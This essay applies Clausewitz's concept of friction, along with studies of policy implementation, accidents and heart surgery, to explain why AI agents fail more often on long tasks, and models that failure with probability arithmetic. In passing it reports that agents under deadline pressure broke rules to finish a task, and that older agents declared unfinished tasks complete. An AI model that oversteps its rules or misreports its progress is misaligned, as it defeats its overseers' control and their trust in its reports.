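# Friction and the accumulation of small errors in long AI agent tasks

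## What did Clausewitz mean by friction, and what is a long task for an AI agent?

Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer and theorist of war, used the word "friction" for the many minor difficulties that make real war differ from war as planned. He took the word from mechanics, and soldiers still use it. Software engineers and AI researchers now use it too, though not always with Clausewitz in mind. An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees its result before choosing the next. Agents fail more often as their tasks get longer, even when each action looks easy. Clausewitz was trying to explain why easy things go wrong in war, so his idea may help explain these failures too, or it may only give them a name.

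### The traveller and the battalion

In his book *On War*, Clausewitz introduces friction with the example of a journey. Towards evening, a traveller expects to finish the last two stages of his day's ride, four or five leagues on the high road. He is using post-horses, hired at stations along the route so that riders can change tired animals for fresh ones. The ride should be easy. But at the second-to-last station he finds no horses, or very bad ones. The road ahead is hilly and poor, the night is dark, and after a great deal of trouble he is glad to reach the next station, even though its lodgings are miserable.

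These setbacks are ordinary, and none of them stops him, but he loses time and comfort. The losses also compound a little, since waiting for horses means he rides more of the road in the dark. Clausewitz thought war went the same way. "Everything is very simple in War," he wrote, in J. J. Graham's 1873 translation, "but the simplest thing is difficult." Countless petty circumstances, too small for any plan to include, leave an army short of its goal.

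Clausewitz used the word "friction" in two senses. In the general sense, it is whatever distinguishes real war from war on paper or, for any undertaking, everything that makes a plan harder to carry out than the plan suggests. The narrow sense, internal friction, is the resistance that comes from the interaction of the many parts of one's own organisation. An army looks like a machine, but every part of it is made up of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause a delay. Friction therefore occurs throughout an army, rather than at a few points as in a machine, and everywhere it combines with chance events, such as fog that keeps a report from reaching the general or rain that turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one.

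The two senses collide in the last chapter of Book One. There Clausewitz lists danger, bodily exertion, information and friction as the elements that make war a resistant medium, and then gathers all four under the name of "a general friction". Friction is thus one item on the list and also the title of the list. (The only oil he knows for it, he adds, is an army's habituation to war.)

Clausewitz first used "friction" in a narrow sense, to mean disagreement within the army's own command. Barry Watts's *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004) traces the word to a letter that Clausewitz wrote to his future wife on 29 September 1806, less than three weeks before France defeated Prussia at Jena and Auerstädt. The Prussian army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff at the time, and Clausewitz complained that his mentor, Gerhard von Scharnhorst, was paralysed by "constant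 friction with the opinions of others". By 1811 Clausewitz had widened the term to include chance, and in 1812 he sent the Prussian crown prince a list of eight causes of friction, including rumours, supply and poor knowledge of the enemy.

In *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*, Olivia Garard (2023) argues that friction in the general sense is a condition, not an object. An opponent can make a situation more dangerous or confusing but cannot unleash friction itself, because the word describes how a person's plans relate to that person's actions. Garard, a former US Marine officer, thinks this may be why Clausewitz's example is about travel and not fighting. In her modern version, a late incoming plane, a gate change and maintenance delay a flight until the crew runs out of permitted working hours and the airline cancels it. Clausewitz's traveller arrives late, but her passenger never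 leaves, because delays that were each tolerable together crossed a limit. Garard does not remark on this difference.

### Watts's eight sources

Clausewitz died before he could revise most of *On War*, and the book contains no full inventory of what causes friction. Watts, a retired US Air Force officer, put one together. He started from the elements in Book One, separated chance from internal friction, and added three more sources that he found elsewhere in the text:

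- danger, which impairs the ability to think and act
- physical exertion, which does the same more slowly
- uncertain and imperfect information
- internal friction, the resistance within one's own forces
- chance events that nobody could readily foresee
- physical and political limits on the use of force
- the unpredictability of dealing with an enemy who has a will of his own
- a mismatch between ends and means, for which Watts's example is the American war in Vietnam

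This list is a reconstruction. Watts acknowledges that it goes well beyond most readings of the book, and he offers it as close to what Clausewitz might have reached had he lived longer. It differs from the 1812 list, which also has eight items. Danger and exertion have no obvious counterpart in software, but imperfect information and internal friction clearly do.

Watts raises the objection that a concept broad enough to include fog, fatigue and the Vietnam War includes everything, and he answers it by reducing the list to three roots. The first is that human beings have physical and mental limits. The second is that information is scattered across places and times, so nobody has all of it when making a decision. The third is that combat is nonlinear, meaning that tiny differences can grow into large ones.

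For nonlinearity, Watts draws on a computer model of a battle that James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa built at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute. When the Blue side started with 500 troops, the Red side could win with as few as 884 and lose with as many as 1,623, and the winner changed back and forth in between. The erratic results came from a rule that called in reinforcements according to the state of the battle. When the modellers scheduled the reinforcements in advance, the chaos generally disappeared. They warned against drawing conclusions about real war from such a simple model, but it does show that small differences can matter a great deal when later decisions depend on earlier results. An AI agent also chooses each action based on what its earlier actions produced, though this is an analogy that Watts does not draw.

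The three roots only partly answer the complaint, because nearly any failure still fits under one of them, and a concept that fits every failure doesn't help predict any of them. Friction can explain why agents fail at long tasks only if it leads to more definite predictions, such as how fast failures should accumulate as a task gets longer.

### Does better technology remove friction?

Watts was arguing against optimism about military technology. In the 1990s some American officers expected sensors and computer networks to let commanders "see and understand everything on a battlefield", and a study group at a Washington policy centre foresaw information of "near-perfect clarity and accuracy". Watts tested the idea on the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition used satellites, laser-guided bombs and stealth aircraft to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. He had worked on the official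 survey of the air campaign, and he recognised most of its problems from his own combat missions over North Vietnam.

On the second and third nights of the war, crews of F-117 stealth aircraft aborted or failed in more than half of their planned strikes because of low cloud over Baghdad. On 25 February bad weather grounded the F-117s altogether. Iraqi anti-aircraft fire kept other planes so high that pilots with unguided bombs had little chance of hitting a bridge. By the last days of the war, coalition intelligence had identified fewer than half of the sites in Iraq's nuclear programme, so even the most accurate bombs could not be aimed at the rest. On the ground, one corps commander halted for the night although his superior, General Norman Schwarzkopf, wanted him to move quickly. By the fourth day of the ground offensive Schwarzkopf did not know where his leading units were, and part of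 the Republican Guard, the force he most wanted to destroy, escaped.

All this is good evidence that friction persisted despite the new technology. Watts has only thin evidence for his larger claim that it had hardly shrunk in half a century. He compares the Gulf War with the German conquest of France in 1940, another lopsided victory in which the winners let a beaten army escape (some 338,000 Allied troops, from Dunkirk). But he concedes that no measure of friction exists, so he uses rough substitutes, such as how quickly each side could make and carry out decisions. He also chose the two campaigns because they were alike, and two similar cases cannot establish a trend. He has better support for his more modest point that technology gave the coalition an enormous advantage over Iraq but did not remove the coalition's own difficulties. Watts expects that friction held down in some areas will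 "balloon" in others.

People now have the same argument about AI. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a vendor's pitch, promises that agents will eliminate the pauses in military activity that puzzled Clausewitz. Zach Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, had already warned against believing that AI and networked sensors were about to give commanders unprecedented awareness of the battlefield. An article in Military Strategy Magazine reports experiments at the US Army War College in which language models calculated unreliably, reasoned poorly about geography and had no dependable memory over long stretches of work. The article doubts that such models can carry out strings of staff tasks on their own. This doubt is about the AI's own work, whereas the optimists' claims were about the general's. It applies to the models of the time, and the article acknowledges that the technology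 had already moved on.

### What an agent is, and what makes a task long

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text once. Pedersen's *The Importance of Being Idempotent* describes how it becomes an agent when a loop calls the model, reads the output, runs a tool and repeats. A tool is any program the model can call, such as a search engine or an accounting system. One action together with its result is a step, and one complete attempt at a task is a run. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. A long run produces more text than fits, so the harness, the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, checks and restarts, largely determines what to keep in the window and what to store elsewhere.

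Suppose a company has an agent reconcile its accounts at the end of the month. For each invoice, the agent finds the matching purchase order, looks up the terms agreed with the vendor, works out any adjustment and updates the ledger. None of these actions would be hard for a bookkeeper, but the run consists of several hundred of them.

*Staying on Task* (2026) describes a larger version, with 20,000 invoice lines, and notes that a wrong ledger at the end reveals little about what went wrong. The agent may have retrieved the wrong terms, miscalculated an adjustment or dropped an invoice. It may also have slipped out of alignment, so that every later decision was applied to the wrong record, whereas a miscalculated adjustment spoils only one line. The traveller knows at once that the station has no horses, but an agent that has misread a vendor's terms may get no signal, because the accounting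 system accepts wrong figures as readily as right ones.

Tests on realistic office work show that an agent can do most of a task correctly and still fail it. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports an agent that earned 16 of 20 points on one workflow but did not complete it, partly because of a date error that it never detected. For *APEX-Accounting* (2026), Benchek, Bennett and colleagues had experts write 160 accounting tasks, including reconciliations, and the criteria for grading them. The best of nine models met 56.4% of the criteria on average, but no model scored above 2.6% on pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at the same task succeed. Even with eight attempts, the best model completed only 21.5% of the tasks at least once.

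Those figures describe separate tasks. In mid-2025, the research group Penrose Labs tested models on one continuous task, giving them a year of financial data from a real software company and having them close the accounts month by month. The Australian trade outlet ifa reported that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but later diverged by more than 15%. The researchers attributed this to compounding errors, though the gap alone does not show whether many small mistakes or a few bad ones caused it.

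The length of a task can be measured by the number of steps or by the hours a skilled person would need to do it. These measures can differ, since a difficult diagnosis may take an expert a day but few actions, while a reconciliation takes many easy ones. Engineers often use elapsed time. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani (2026) uses the term for agents that keep making progress over hours, days or weeks, across many context windows, and that can recover from a failure and resume. He contrasts them with older agents built for a single session, which forgot things, declared unfinished tasks complete and reintroduced a bug they had fixed nine turns before.

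A simulation can cover a long period in one run. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had models run an imaginary start-up for a simulated year, over hundreds of turns, choosing contracts and managing staff while the payroll grew. Of the 12 models tested in April 2026, only three consistently ended with more than the $200,000 they started with.

### Friction in writing about software and AI

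Much current research uses the word more narrowly than Clausewitz did. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) defines friction as any event in a conversation that slows the user's progress towards a goal, and reports it in 49.7% of the conversations analysed. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) studies recorded sessions with coding agents and counts individual frictions: a stretch where progress stalled, work that someone later undid, a needed fact that arrived late. It does not count a slip that the agent repaired straight away without a response from the user. Both definitions turn Garard's condition into something researchers can count, but they miss any difficulty that left no visible mark on the session.

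Other writers start from Clausewitz, but few of them write about long tasks. Rodrick Wallace, in *Carl von Clausewitz, the Fog-of-War, and the AI Revolution*, uses information theory and control theory to study how systems that must perceive and decide in real time break down under fog and friction. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had AI models play out nuclear crises against each other and added random accidents that escalated a move beyond what the player intended. Accidents occurred in 86% of the matches, and neither side could tell an accidental escalation from a deliberate one. This is friction between adversaries, which is very different from friction in a task like bookkeeping. In *The Digital Battle Staff* (2026), Jeep Marshall, a retired US Army officer, draws on military organisation instead, and claims that armies solved the problem of coordinating many agents two centuries ago.

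Falltide's undated essay *Friction, or, Why AI Will Not Replace White-Collar Jobs* retells the traveller's story to argue that AI can do tasks but not jobs. It argues that employees hold together a company's patchwork of old software and spreadsheets, and that much office work consists of exceptions. The forecast has aged, since the essay's examples of what AI can do are summarising a text and generating an image, and agents now attempt whole workflows. The essay is still useful as a description of where an accounts agent will run into trouble.

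Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, come closest to a theory of friction building up over an agent's run, although they take the metaphor from physics and do not cite Clausewitz. In their model each step adds some error or resistance, ε, from a failed tool, an ambiguity or the like. The gap between expected and actual progress after t steps is the running total:

Δₜ = |ε₀| + |ε₁| + … + |εₜ|

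As the gap widens, the remaining work grows while the remaining budget of steps shrinks. They call the ratio of remaining work to remaining steps "pressure", and argue that past some threshold the agent will break a rule to finish. The sum contains only absolute values, so it can never fall, and an error the agent repairs counts as much as one it misses.

The paper presents the equations as conceptual, and its experiments test rule-breaking more than accumulation. In the tasks, the only feasible or efficient route to the goal broke a rule. One task, for example, was to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning without flying. When pressure went from low to high, GPT-4o's score for keeping to the rules fell from 0.711 to 0.545, while its success rate rose from 0.609 to 0.690. These results are evidence of what an agent does when it is blocked, not of how small errors add up over hundreds of ordinary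 steps.

In *Software Friction*, the software engineer Hillel Wayne quotes Clausewitz and lists examples of friction from his own trade: a vendor changes an interface, an update breaks something, a colleague falls ill, or the client wants something else. He argues that friction matters more over long periods because more things can go wrong. He also says it compounds, so that two setbacks are more than twice as bad as one. Most systems have some slack and can adjust to a first problem, but the adjustment leaves them less able to cope with the next. Repairs can also add friction, as when an update that closes a security hole is incompatible with the rest of the program.

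Wayne makes two separate claims here, both observations from practice without measurements. The first is that more steps give more chances to fail, which is true even if setbacks are independent of each other. The second is that setbacks compound, meaning that one setback leaves the system less able to handle the next. On the first claim alone, the accounts agent's risk is no higher at invoice 400 than at invoice 4. If Wayne is right about compounding, invoice 400 is riskier whenever something has already gone wrong earlier in the task.

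## How do minor setbacks bring down human plans?

Researchers in other fields have looked more closely than Wayne did at how small things defeat people's plans. A study of a jobs programme partly supports his point about more chances to fail. A simulation of accidents and a study of heart surgery suggest two different ways that setbacks could compound, as he claims.

### Seventy agreements in Oakland

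In the late 1960s the US Economic Development Administration tried to create permanent jobs for minority workers in Oakland, California. The agency planned to pay for a hangar and a terminal, and a private company would lease the terminal, expand its business and hire the workers. The money was available, local leaders seemed willing and there was little open conflict, but several years later the project had achieved almost nothing.

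The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky investigated why in *Implementation* (1973), which became a classic in the study of public policy. The causes they found were "of a prosaic and everyday character" (quoted in O'Toole's *The EDA in Oakland*, 2011). Many people had to approve parts of the project and then keep to what they had agreed. Pressman and Wildavsky called this difficulty "the complexity of joint action". It is closely analogous to Clausewitz's internal friction.

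They counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. If each had a 99% chance of going through, whatever happened to the others, the chance of all 70 going through would be 0.99 to the power of 70, or about 49%. At 95% per agreement, the programme's chance falls below 3%, so it would very probably fail even though each agreement was very likely. At 90%, its chance is about 1 in 1,600. For the whole programme to have a 90% chance, each agreement would need about 99.85%. The same calculation applies to any series of independent steps that must all succeed.

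The percentages are assumptions, though, because nobody measured how likely any official in Oakland was to agree. O'Toole complains that Pressman and Wildavsky told a gripping story and then fitted a theory to it. The arithmetic also predicts too many failures. Plenty of public works need dozens of approvals, and if the odds were this bad, hardly anyone would finish one.

Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, kept the probability theory but changed the assumptions. When an official says no, people ask again. If a request has a 90% chance of success and a refusal leaves the odds of a second request unchanged, the chance of getting a yes within two tries is 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9), or 99%. This makes an enormous difference over 70 agreements, as some simple calculations show:

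| Chance that a single request succeeds | All 70 succeed, one try each | Up to two tries each | Up to three tries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 2.8% | 84% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% | 93% |
| 80% | about 1 in 6 million | 6% | 57% |

Besides persistence, Bowen discusses three other tactics. Organisers can package several approvals together. Grouping the 70 approvals into packages of seven leaves ten to win, and if each package has a 90% chance, the chance of winning all ten is 35%. Organisers can also start a bandwagon, so that each person who agrees makes the next more likely to agree. If the first request has a 90% chance and each yes halves the risk that the next request is refused, all 70 succeed about 81% of the time. Finally, they can cut back the policy itself, which reduces both the number of approvals they need and what the policy can achieve.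 Bowen's conclusion is much more optimistic than Pressman and Wildavsky's.

Bowen's tactics have limits too. Asking again works this well only if the refusal came from bad luck or timing, since an official with a firm legal objection will refuse again. A package may be harder to pass than any of its parts. Each new attempt also takes time, so a programme can avoid outright refusal and still, like Oakland's, have achieved very little after several years. But her main point holds: we can't judge a plan's chances well from the number of steps unless we also know whether people can retry a failed step and how much time and effort that takes.

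In a bandwagon, earlier successes make later ones easier. Earlier setbacks can also make later successes harder, and then the chances are not independent, as simple multiplication requires them to be. *Public Policy Implementation Modeling*, a conference paper that follows up on *Implementation*, explores this general kind of feedback. It offers a first draft of a model of the Oakland case using system dynamics, a method for simulating how quantities build up and affect one another. Two management researchers had already used the method to study accidents.

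### A backlog that feeds itself

*Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) examines how a series of ordinary interruptions can end in catastrophe. It begins with the collision of two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am, at Tenerife on 27 March 1977. Both planes had landed there because a bomb had closed the airport at Las Palmas. The KLM crew were in danger of exceeding their permitted working hours. The runways were narrow for a 747, messages from the control tower were garbled, and cloud was drifting along the runway.

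None of this was especially new to an experienced crew. But Karl Weick, the organisational theorist whose analysis Rudolph and Repenning started from, argued that each interruption used up some of the crew's attention, until they communicated badly and noticed less. The KLM captain began his take-off without clearance. Cloud hid the Pan Am plane, which had missed its turn-off, and the collision killed 583 people.

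Rudolph and Repenning built a mathematical model from this account, other case studies, and research on stress. In the model, an interruption is an unexpected outside event that stops people from finishing what they were doing. The model includes only interruptions that people already know how to resolve, and it measures each by the number of mental steps needed to resolve it. For an air traffic controller, one more approaching plane might take a few steps, while a plane with serious mechanical trouble might take many.

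The model works rather like a bath. Interruptions flow in, collect in a pool of unfinished business and drain away as people deal with them. If someone handles an interruption wrongly, it stays in the pool. The size of the pool determines the level of stress:

stress = (interruptions pending ÷ time in which people want to clear them) ÷ normal rate of clearing them

Suppose a crew normally clears 10 units a minute and wants to clear everything pending within a minute. Stress is 1 when 10 units are pending and 2 when 20 are pending, because the crew would then have to work at twice its normal speed.

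Stress, in turn, changes how fast the pool drains. Moderate stress makes people work faster, but too much slows them down and causes errors, because they have more unfinished tasks to track, lose sight of the wider situation and concentrate on the wrong problem. Psychologists call this inverted-U relationship between stress and performance the Yerkes-Dodson law.

While stress is moderate, a larger backlog makes people work faster, which shrinks the backlog again. Past the peak of the curve, a larger backlog slows them down. They can still recover if they clear interruptions faster than new ones arrive. The tipping point comes when their pace drops to the rate of arrival. Beyond it, the backlog grows and slows them further, and the system collapses even if nothing else unusual happens.

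Rudolph and Repenning showed how small a difference can separate recovery from collapse when a team faces a stream of interruptions. In one simulation, they doubled the rate of interruptions for one minute. The backlog rose, the simulated team sped up, and the system soon returned to normal. In another, they raised the rate by 120% for one minute. The team sped up at first and then faltered. By about the seventh minute it was clearing interruptions more slowly than they normally arrive, and it never recovered. If the usual flow is ten interruptions a minute, the second simulation had only two more than the first. Those two could be of any kind, including ones the same team would have handled easily ten minutes earlier.

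Real interruptions arrive unevenly, so the researchers also added random variation. With an average of ten interruptions a minute and a standard deviation of one, the simulated team coped. When the standard deviation was raised to two, the team coped for more than 50 minutes, then crossed the tipping point during a busy spell and collapsed within a few minutes. The researchers then ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variability. The average time to collapse fell steeply as variability rose, but runs at the same level also differed widely by chance. At the lowest level, one team lasted 78 minutes and another lasted 15,000, or more than ten days.

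The more slack a team has, the larger the shock it can absorb. When a team is working at its maximum rate, even the slightest disturbance starts a collapse. Rudolph and Repenning think the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, was probably close to its limit on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting gunboats in the Persian Gulf, one of its guns had jammed, and crew members sometimes heard different messages in their left and right ears. They had seven minutes to decide what to do about an approaching aircraft. They shot it down, but it was an airliner, and all 290 people on board died.

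Adding people moves the tipping point further away but does not remove it, partly because they have to coordinate with each other. The tipping point is hard to see coming because, up to the peak of the curve, working a little harder does solve the problem, and people come to believe from experience that they are in control. Once the backlog is high, stopping to rethink can make matters worse because interruptions keep arriving.

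For this reason Rudolph and Repenning favour rules that people set in advance and follow without argument. Climbing teams on Everest, for example, often fix a time at which everyone must turn back, whether or not they have reached the summit. Another remedy is to reduce the load. One night an aircraft carrier had several planes with mechanical trouble waiting to land, and the crew sent the worst of them to an airfield on the mainland. The plane ran out of fuel on the way, and its two pilots ejected safely. The navy lost a plane worth at least $38 million, but the diversion may have kept the carrier's crew from losing control of the rest.

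This theory is supported by simulations, but nobody counted the interruptions pending in the KLM cockpit. The tipping point follows from assuming that unresolved interruptions do not go away and that enough of them make people perform worse. The second assumption relies on the Yerkes-Dodson law, which came from experiments with mice and electric shocks, and critics doubt that it holds as widely as psychologists have claimed. Rudolph and Repenning defend it for emergencies that last minutes or a few hours, but they concede that studies of stress over weeks or months often fail to find the curve the law describes. This makes it doubtful that their model would fit a project as slow as Oakland's. They also assume that people discover their errors at once, so the model leaves out mistakes that surface only later.

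### Minor events in heart surgery

De Leval and colleagues (2000), in *Human factors and cardiac surgery*, studied 243 arterial switch operations by 21 surgeons. The patients are newborn babies whose two great arteries grow from the wrong sides of the heart, and without surgery they die. The surgeon swaps the arteries and reattaches the coronary arteries, which are thin and tear easily. The operation can last five or six hours. In the study, 6.6% of the babies died, and 24.3% of the operations ended in death or a near miss.

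The team identified two kinds of failure from a researcher's written observations in the operating theatre. Major events could threaten the baby's life. Minor events were failures that nobody would expect to have serious consequences by themselves. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the team found that major events were closely related to death, and that acting to offset the effect of an event sharply reduced the danger. The total number of minor events was also closely related to death. If there were no real link, a result this strong would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

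James Reason, a psychologist who worked on the study, wrote in Flight Safety Australia (2001) that an observer was present at 165 of the operations, although *Role of human factors in pediatric cardiac surgery* (Bhat, 2016) describes observation of all 243. On average, seven things went wrong per operation, one of them major and six minor. The surgical teams compensated for more than half of the major events, and when they did, the risk of death was no higher than usual. They compensated for only a fifth of the minor events, but the number of minor events mattered much more than whether the team compensated for them. The more minor events an operation had, the less likely the team was to cope with a major one. Reason attributed this to minor events gradually wearing down a team's limited capacity to compensate.

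In *Dynamic modelling in a study of surgical error management*, Solis-Trapala, Carthey and colleagues (2007) tested this idea on data from the same study, taking account of earlier events in each operation. Teams that had been through more minor events tended to be less able to compensate for a major one. It made no difference whether they had compensated for the minor events. If a repaired event does as much harm as an unrepaired one, the harm cannot come only from damage left behind. The disruption itself, or the effort of dealing with it, seems to reduce a team's ability to compensate later.

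The difficulty with this explanation is that an event nobody notices can hardly take up much of anyone's attention. According to Bhat, teams usually do not notice minor events and make no conscious attempt to compensate for them. *Depicting adverse events in cardiac theatre*, another review, also reports that many go unnoticed. Unnoticed events may still break the rhythm of the work. Or minor events may be mainly a symptom of poor coordination, which would also make a team handle a crisis worse. The same review associates minor events with distraction and poor communication and not with the complexity of the case, which fits this second possibility rather well. Adjusting for the baby's condition does not rule it out, because the problem would lie with the team.

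In a later study, Paul Barach and colleagues watched heart operations on 102 children and, by Bhat's account, recorded an average of 1.2 major and 15.3 minor events per operation. Teams compensated for about 90% of both kinds. The British teams in the earlier study had compensated for 20% of minor events, and a gap that wide suggests that the two groups of researchers used different definitions. Bhat reports that the number of major events in Barach's study correlated with how patients fared, but mentions no such correlation for minor events. There is therefore stronger evidence that compensation protects patients than that minor events undermine compensation.

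Reason thought that managers undervalue people's ability to compensate for errors. His favourite example is a Boeing 767 that ran out of fuel over Canada in 1983 because of broken gauges, loading errors and mistaken assumptions. The captain, who happened to be a skilled glider pilot, lost height by side-slipping, a glider technique nobody had expected to see in an airliner, and landed on a disused military airfield at Gimli. All 69 people on board survived. Reason worried that organisations which try to eliminate error by making everyone follow the same procedures also eliminate this sort of improvisation.

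No routine told the captain how to glide a 767, so improvisation was necessary. This seems to contradict Rudolph and Repenning's advice to follow rules without question, but their model covers only problems with a known answer. They recognise that novel problems call for improvisation and that many real crises contain both kinds. Reason thought that people can compensate in time only if they have prepared for trouble, just as climbers have to agree on a turnaround time before they set out.

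### Telling the three mechanisms apart

The three bodies of research describe different mechanisms: chances that multiply, a backlog that grows, and small events that use up the capacity to deal with large ones. All three make longer plans more likely to fail, so a higher failure rate in longer plans doesn't distinguish between them. The timing of the setbacks is more informative.

When a plan's chance of success is simply the chances of each step multiplied together, an earlier setback has no effect on later ones. An official seeking 70 agreements has the same chance of getting them all whatever the order and whether they take a month or ten years. The last agreement is no riskier than the first. The best remedies are fewer steps and being able to try again.

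When interruptions form a backlog, their spacing is crucial. Twelve extra interruptions in one minute can overwhelm a team that would hardly notice the same twelve spread over an hour. A quiet spell lets a team that has not yet passed the tipping point recover completely, so the danger depends on how many interruptions are still pending rather than the total since the start. Rudolph and Repenning also suggest that performance first improves and then declines as the backlog grows, a warning sign that others could test.

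If small events during an operation use up the team's capacity to cope, they may do no visible harm until a major event occurs. If that event leads to a death, an investigator who looks only at the last thing that went wrong will blame it and miss the dozen small ones before it. Clearing up small events afterwards would not help much if Solis-Trapala and colleagues are right that the ones a team has compensated for count just as much, so it would be better to prevent them.

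A single disaster is rarely enough to decide between these explanations. The accident at Tenerife fits both, since the KLM crew may have had too many unfinished tasks, or earlier disruptions may have left them too worn down to catch one serious mistake. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need records of many attempts at the same task, showing what went wrong, when, and whether anyone corrected it.

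## How fast should success fall as the number of steps grows?

The arithmetic of Oakland's 70 agreements also applies to an agent. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single error ruins the run, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. If the month-end accounts take 400 steps, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish them without an error in fewer than two runs out of a hundred.

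Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate. If s is the success rate, setting pᵗ equal to s and taking logarithms gives the length H:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

For a success rate of 50% and a p of 0.99, this is −0.693 ÷ −0.01005, or about 69 steps. Other values of p give very different lengths:

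| Chance of getting one step right | Length at 50% success | Length at 90% success | Success on 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 steps | 2 steps | about 1 in 800 million |
| 99% | 69 steps | 10 steps | 1.8% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 105 steps | 67% |

When p is close to 1, the length at 50% success is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. A small gain in accuracy therefore increases this length far more when the agent is already accurate. Raising p from 90% to 91% adds less than one step, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds about 35.

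Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. Suppose each new generation of agents doubles the length of task it can complete half the time, from 64 steps to 128, 256 and 512. Accuracy on a single step then rises from 98.92% to 99.46%, 99.73% and 99.86%. These gains shrink from half a percentage point to about an eighth, so anyone who measured only single-step accuracy would think progress was gradually stopping.

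Under the formula, high reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. Whatever the value of p, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is only about one sixty-ninth of the length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that completes 690-step tasks half the time can complete tasks of only about 10 steps with 99% success.

### The hazard rate

All this assumes that p stays the same throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues use the assumption only for illustration, and their experiments contradict it. The hazard rate can describe a risk that changes during a run. It is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. When p is constant, the hazard rate is 1 − p at every step.

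The chance of completing a task is the product of (1 − hazard) over all its steps. If the hazard is constant, each extra step removes the same fraction of the remaining successes, so success decays exponentially. A hazard that falls as the task goes on flattens the curve of success against length, and one that rises steepens it.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on repetitive tasks with one right answer was nearly perfect when the tasks were short, then dropped to zero around a characteristic length, faster than a constant hazard would allow. The study accounts for the drop with an error rate that rises with task length. The accumulation factor that describes this rise was between 1.003 and 1.10, where 1 would mean no rise, so a slight effect was enough to produce a steep drop. The curve alone doesn't show whether errors become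 more likely late in a task or longer tasks are harder from the first step.

### When errors cluster in the same runs

Runs also differ. A vendor whose terms the agent keeps misreading may appear in only some months' accounts. Errors are then correlated, so a run with one error is likely to have others.

If every run has a 1% chance of error at each step, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. Now suppose half the runs have no chance of error and the other half have a 2% chance at each step. The average chance is still 1%, but the task succeeds 57% of the time, because all of the safe runs succeed and so do 13% of the risky ones.

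When errors cluster in a few runs, more runs succeed, because further errors in a run that has already failed don't lower the success rate. In the extreme case, one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the others never do. The average error rate is again 1%, but 99% of runs succeed.

For this to work, the risk has to vary between runs. If every run has 50 steps with no risk and 50 steps with a 2% risk, the task succeeds 36% of the time, almost the same as the original 37%, because every run has to get through the risky steps.

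The difference is much larger on longer tasks. At 400 steps, the agent with a uniform 1% risk succeeds less than 2% of the time, while the agent with safe and risky runs still succeeds 50% of the time and never falls below that. The task length at which success drops to 50% is therefore 69 steps for the first agent and unlimited for the second. But success drops to 80% at 22 and 25 steps, so the two agents would seem about equally good to someone who tested them only on short tasks.

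The mixture also makes the hazard rate fall. It is 1% at the first step, 0.53% after 50 steps without an error, 0.23% after 100 and 0.03% after 200. The rate falls because risky runs fail and drop out, which leaves a larger share of safe ones, even though no individual run has become safer. A falling hazard rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent gets better as it works. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, because they show whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks or could happen on any of them.

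### When one error causes another

Wayne's claim that setbacks compound concerns a different sort of dependence, in which an error makes later errors in the same run more likely. If any error is fatal, this can't push the success rate below pᵗ, because the run has already failed by the time one error can lead to others.

Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of error at each step until its first mistake, and a 10% chance at each step after that. After 100 steps, 37% of runs are still free of errors, as before, but the average number of errors per run rises from 1 to 4.3. An analyst who saw an average error rate of 4.3% and raised 0.957 to the power of 100 would predict that about 1% of runs succeed. The formula's p should be the agent's accuracy on steps where nothing has yet gone wrong.

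The extra errors matter if a run can survive a few mistakes. Suppose a 100-step run can absorb three errors and fails at the fourth. With independent errors at 1% per step, 98% of runs would succeed. If the first error raises the later rate to 10%, only about 50% would. Sinha and colleagues found that some language models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in view, a tendency called self-conditioning. It lowers the success rate only if a run can survive at least one error, because otherwise the run has already failed. An error rate that rises for some other reason, such as the amount of text in the context window, also lowers the chance of an error-free run.

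### LeCun's argument that errors doom language models

The best-known use of the formula is by Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and, at the time, Meta. He applied it to text generation in March 2023, in slides for a debate on whether language models need to perceive the world to understand it. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on the ones before it. In his later lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He calls such models "doomed" and says the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)."

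Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that if e, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.1%, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 700 tokens. That is around 500 English words. Training can reduce e, but LeCun doubts it can do so for everything people might ask. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he suggests that training on typical questions might cover 80% of what people ask, leaving a very long tail of unusual questions. He proposes a system that works out an answer in an abstract form, improving it step by step, before putting it into words.

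In the same interview, LeCun calls the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still presenting the argument in September 2025, with the assumption now written on the slide.

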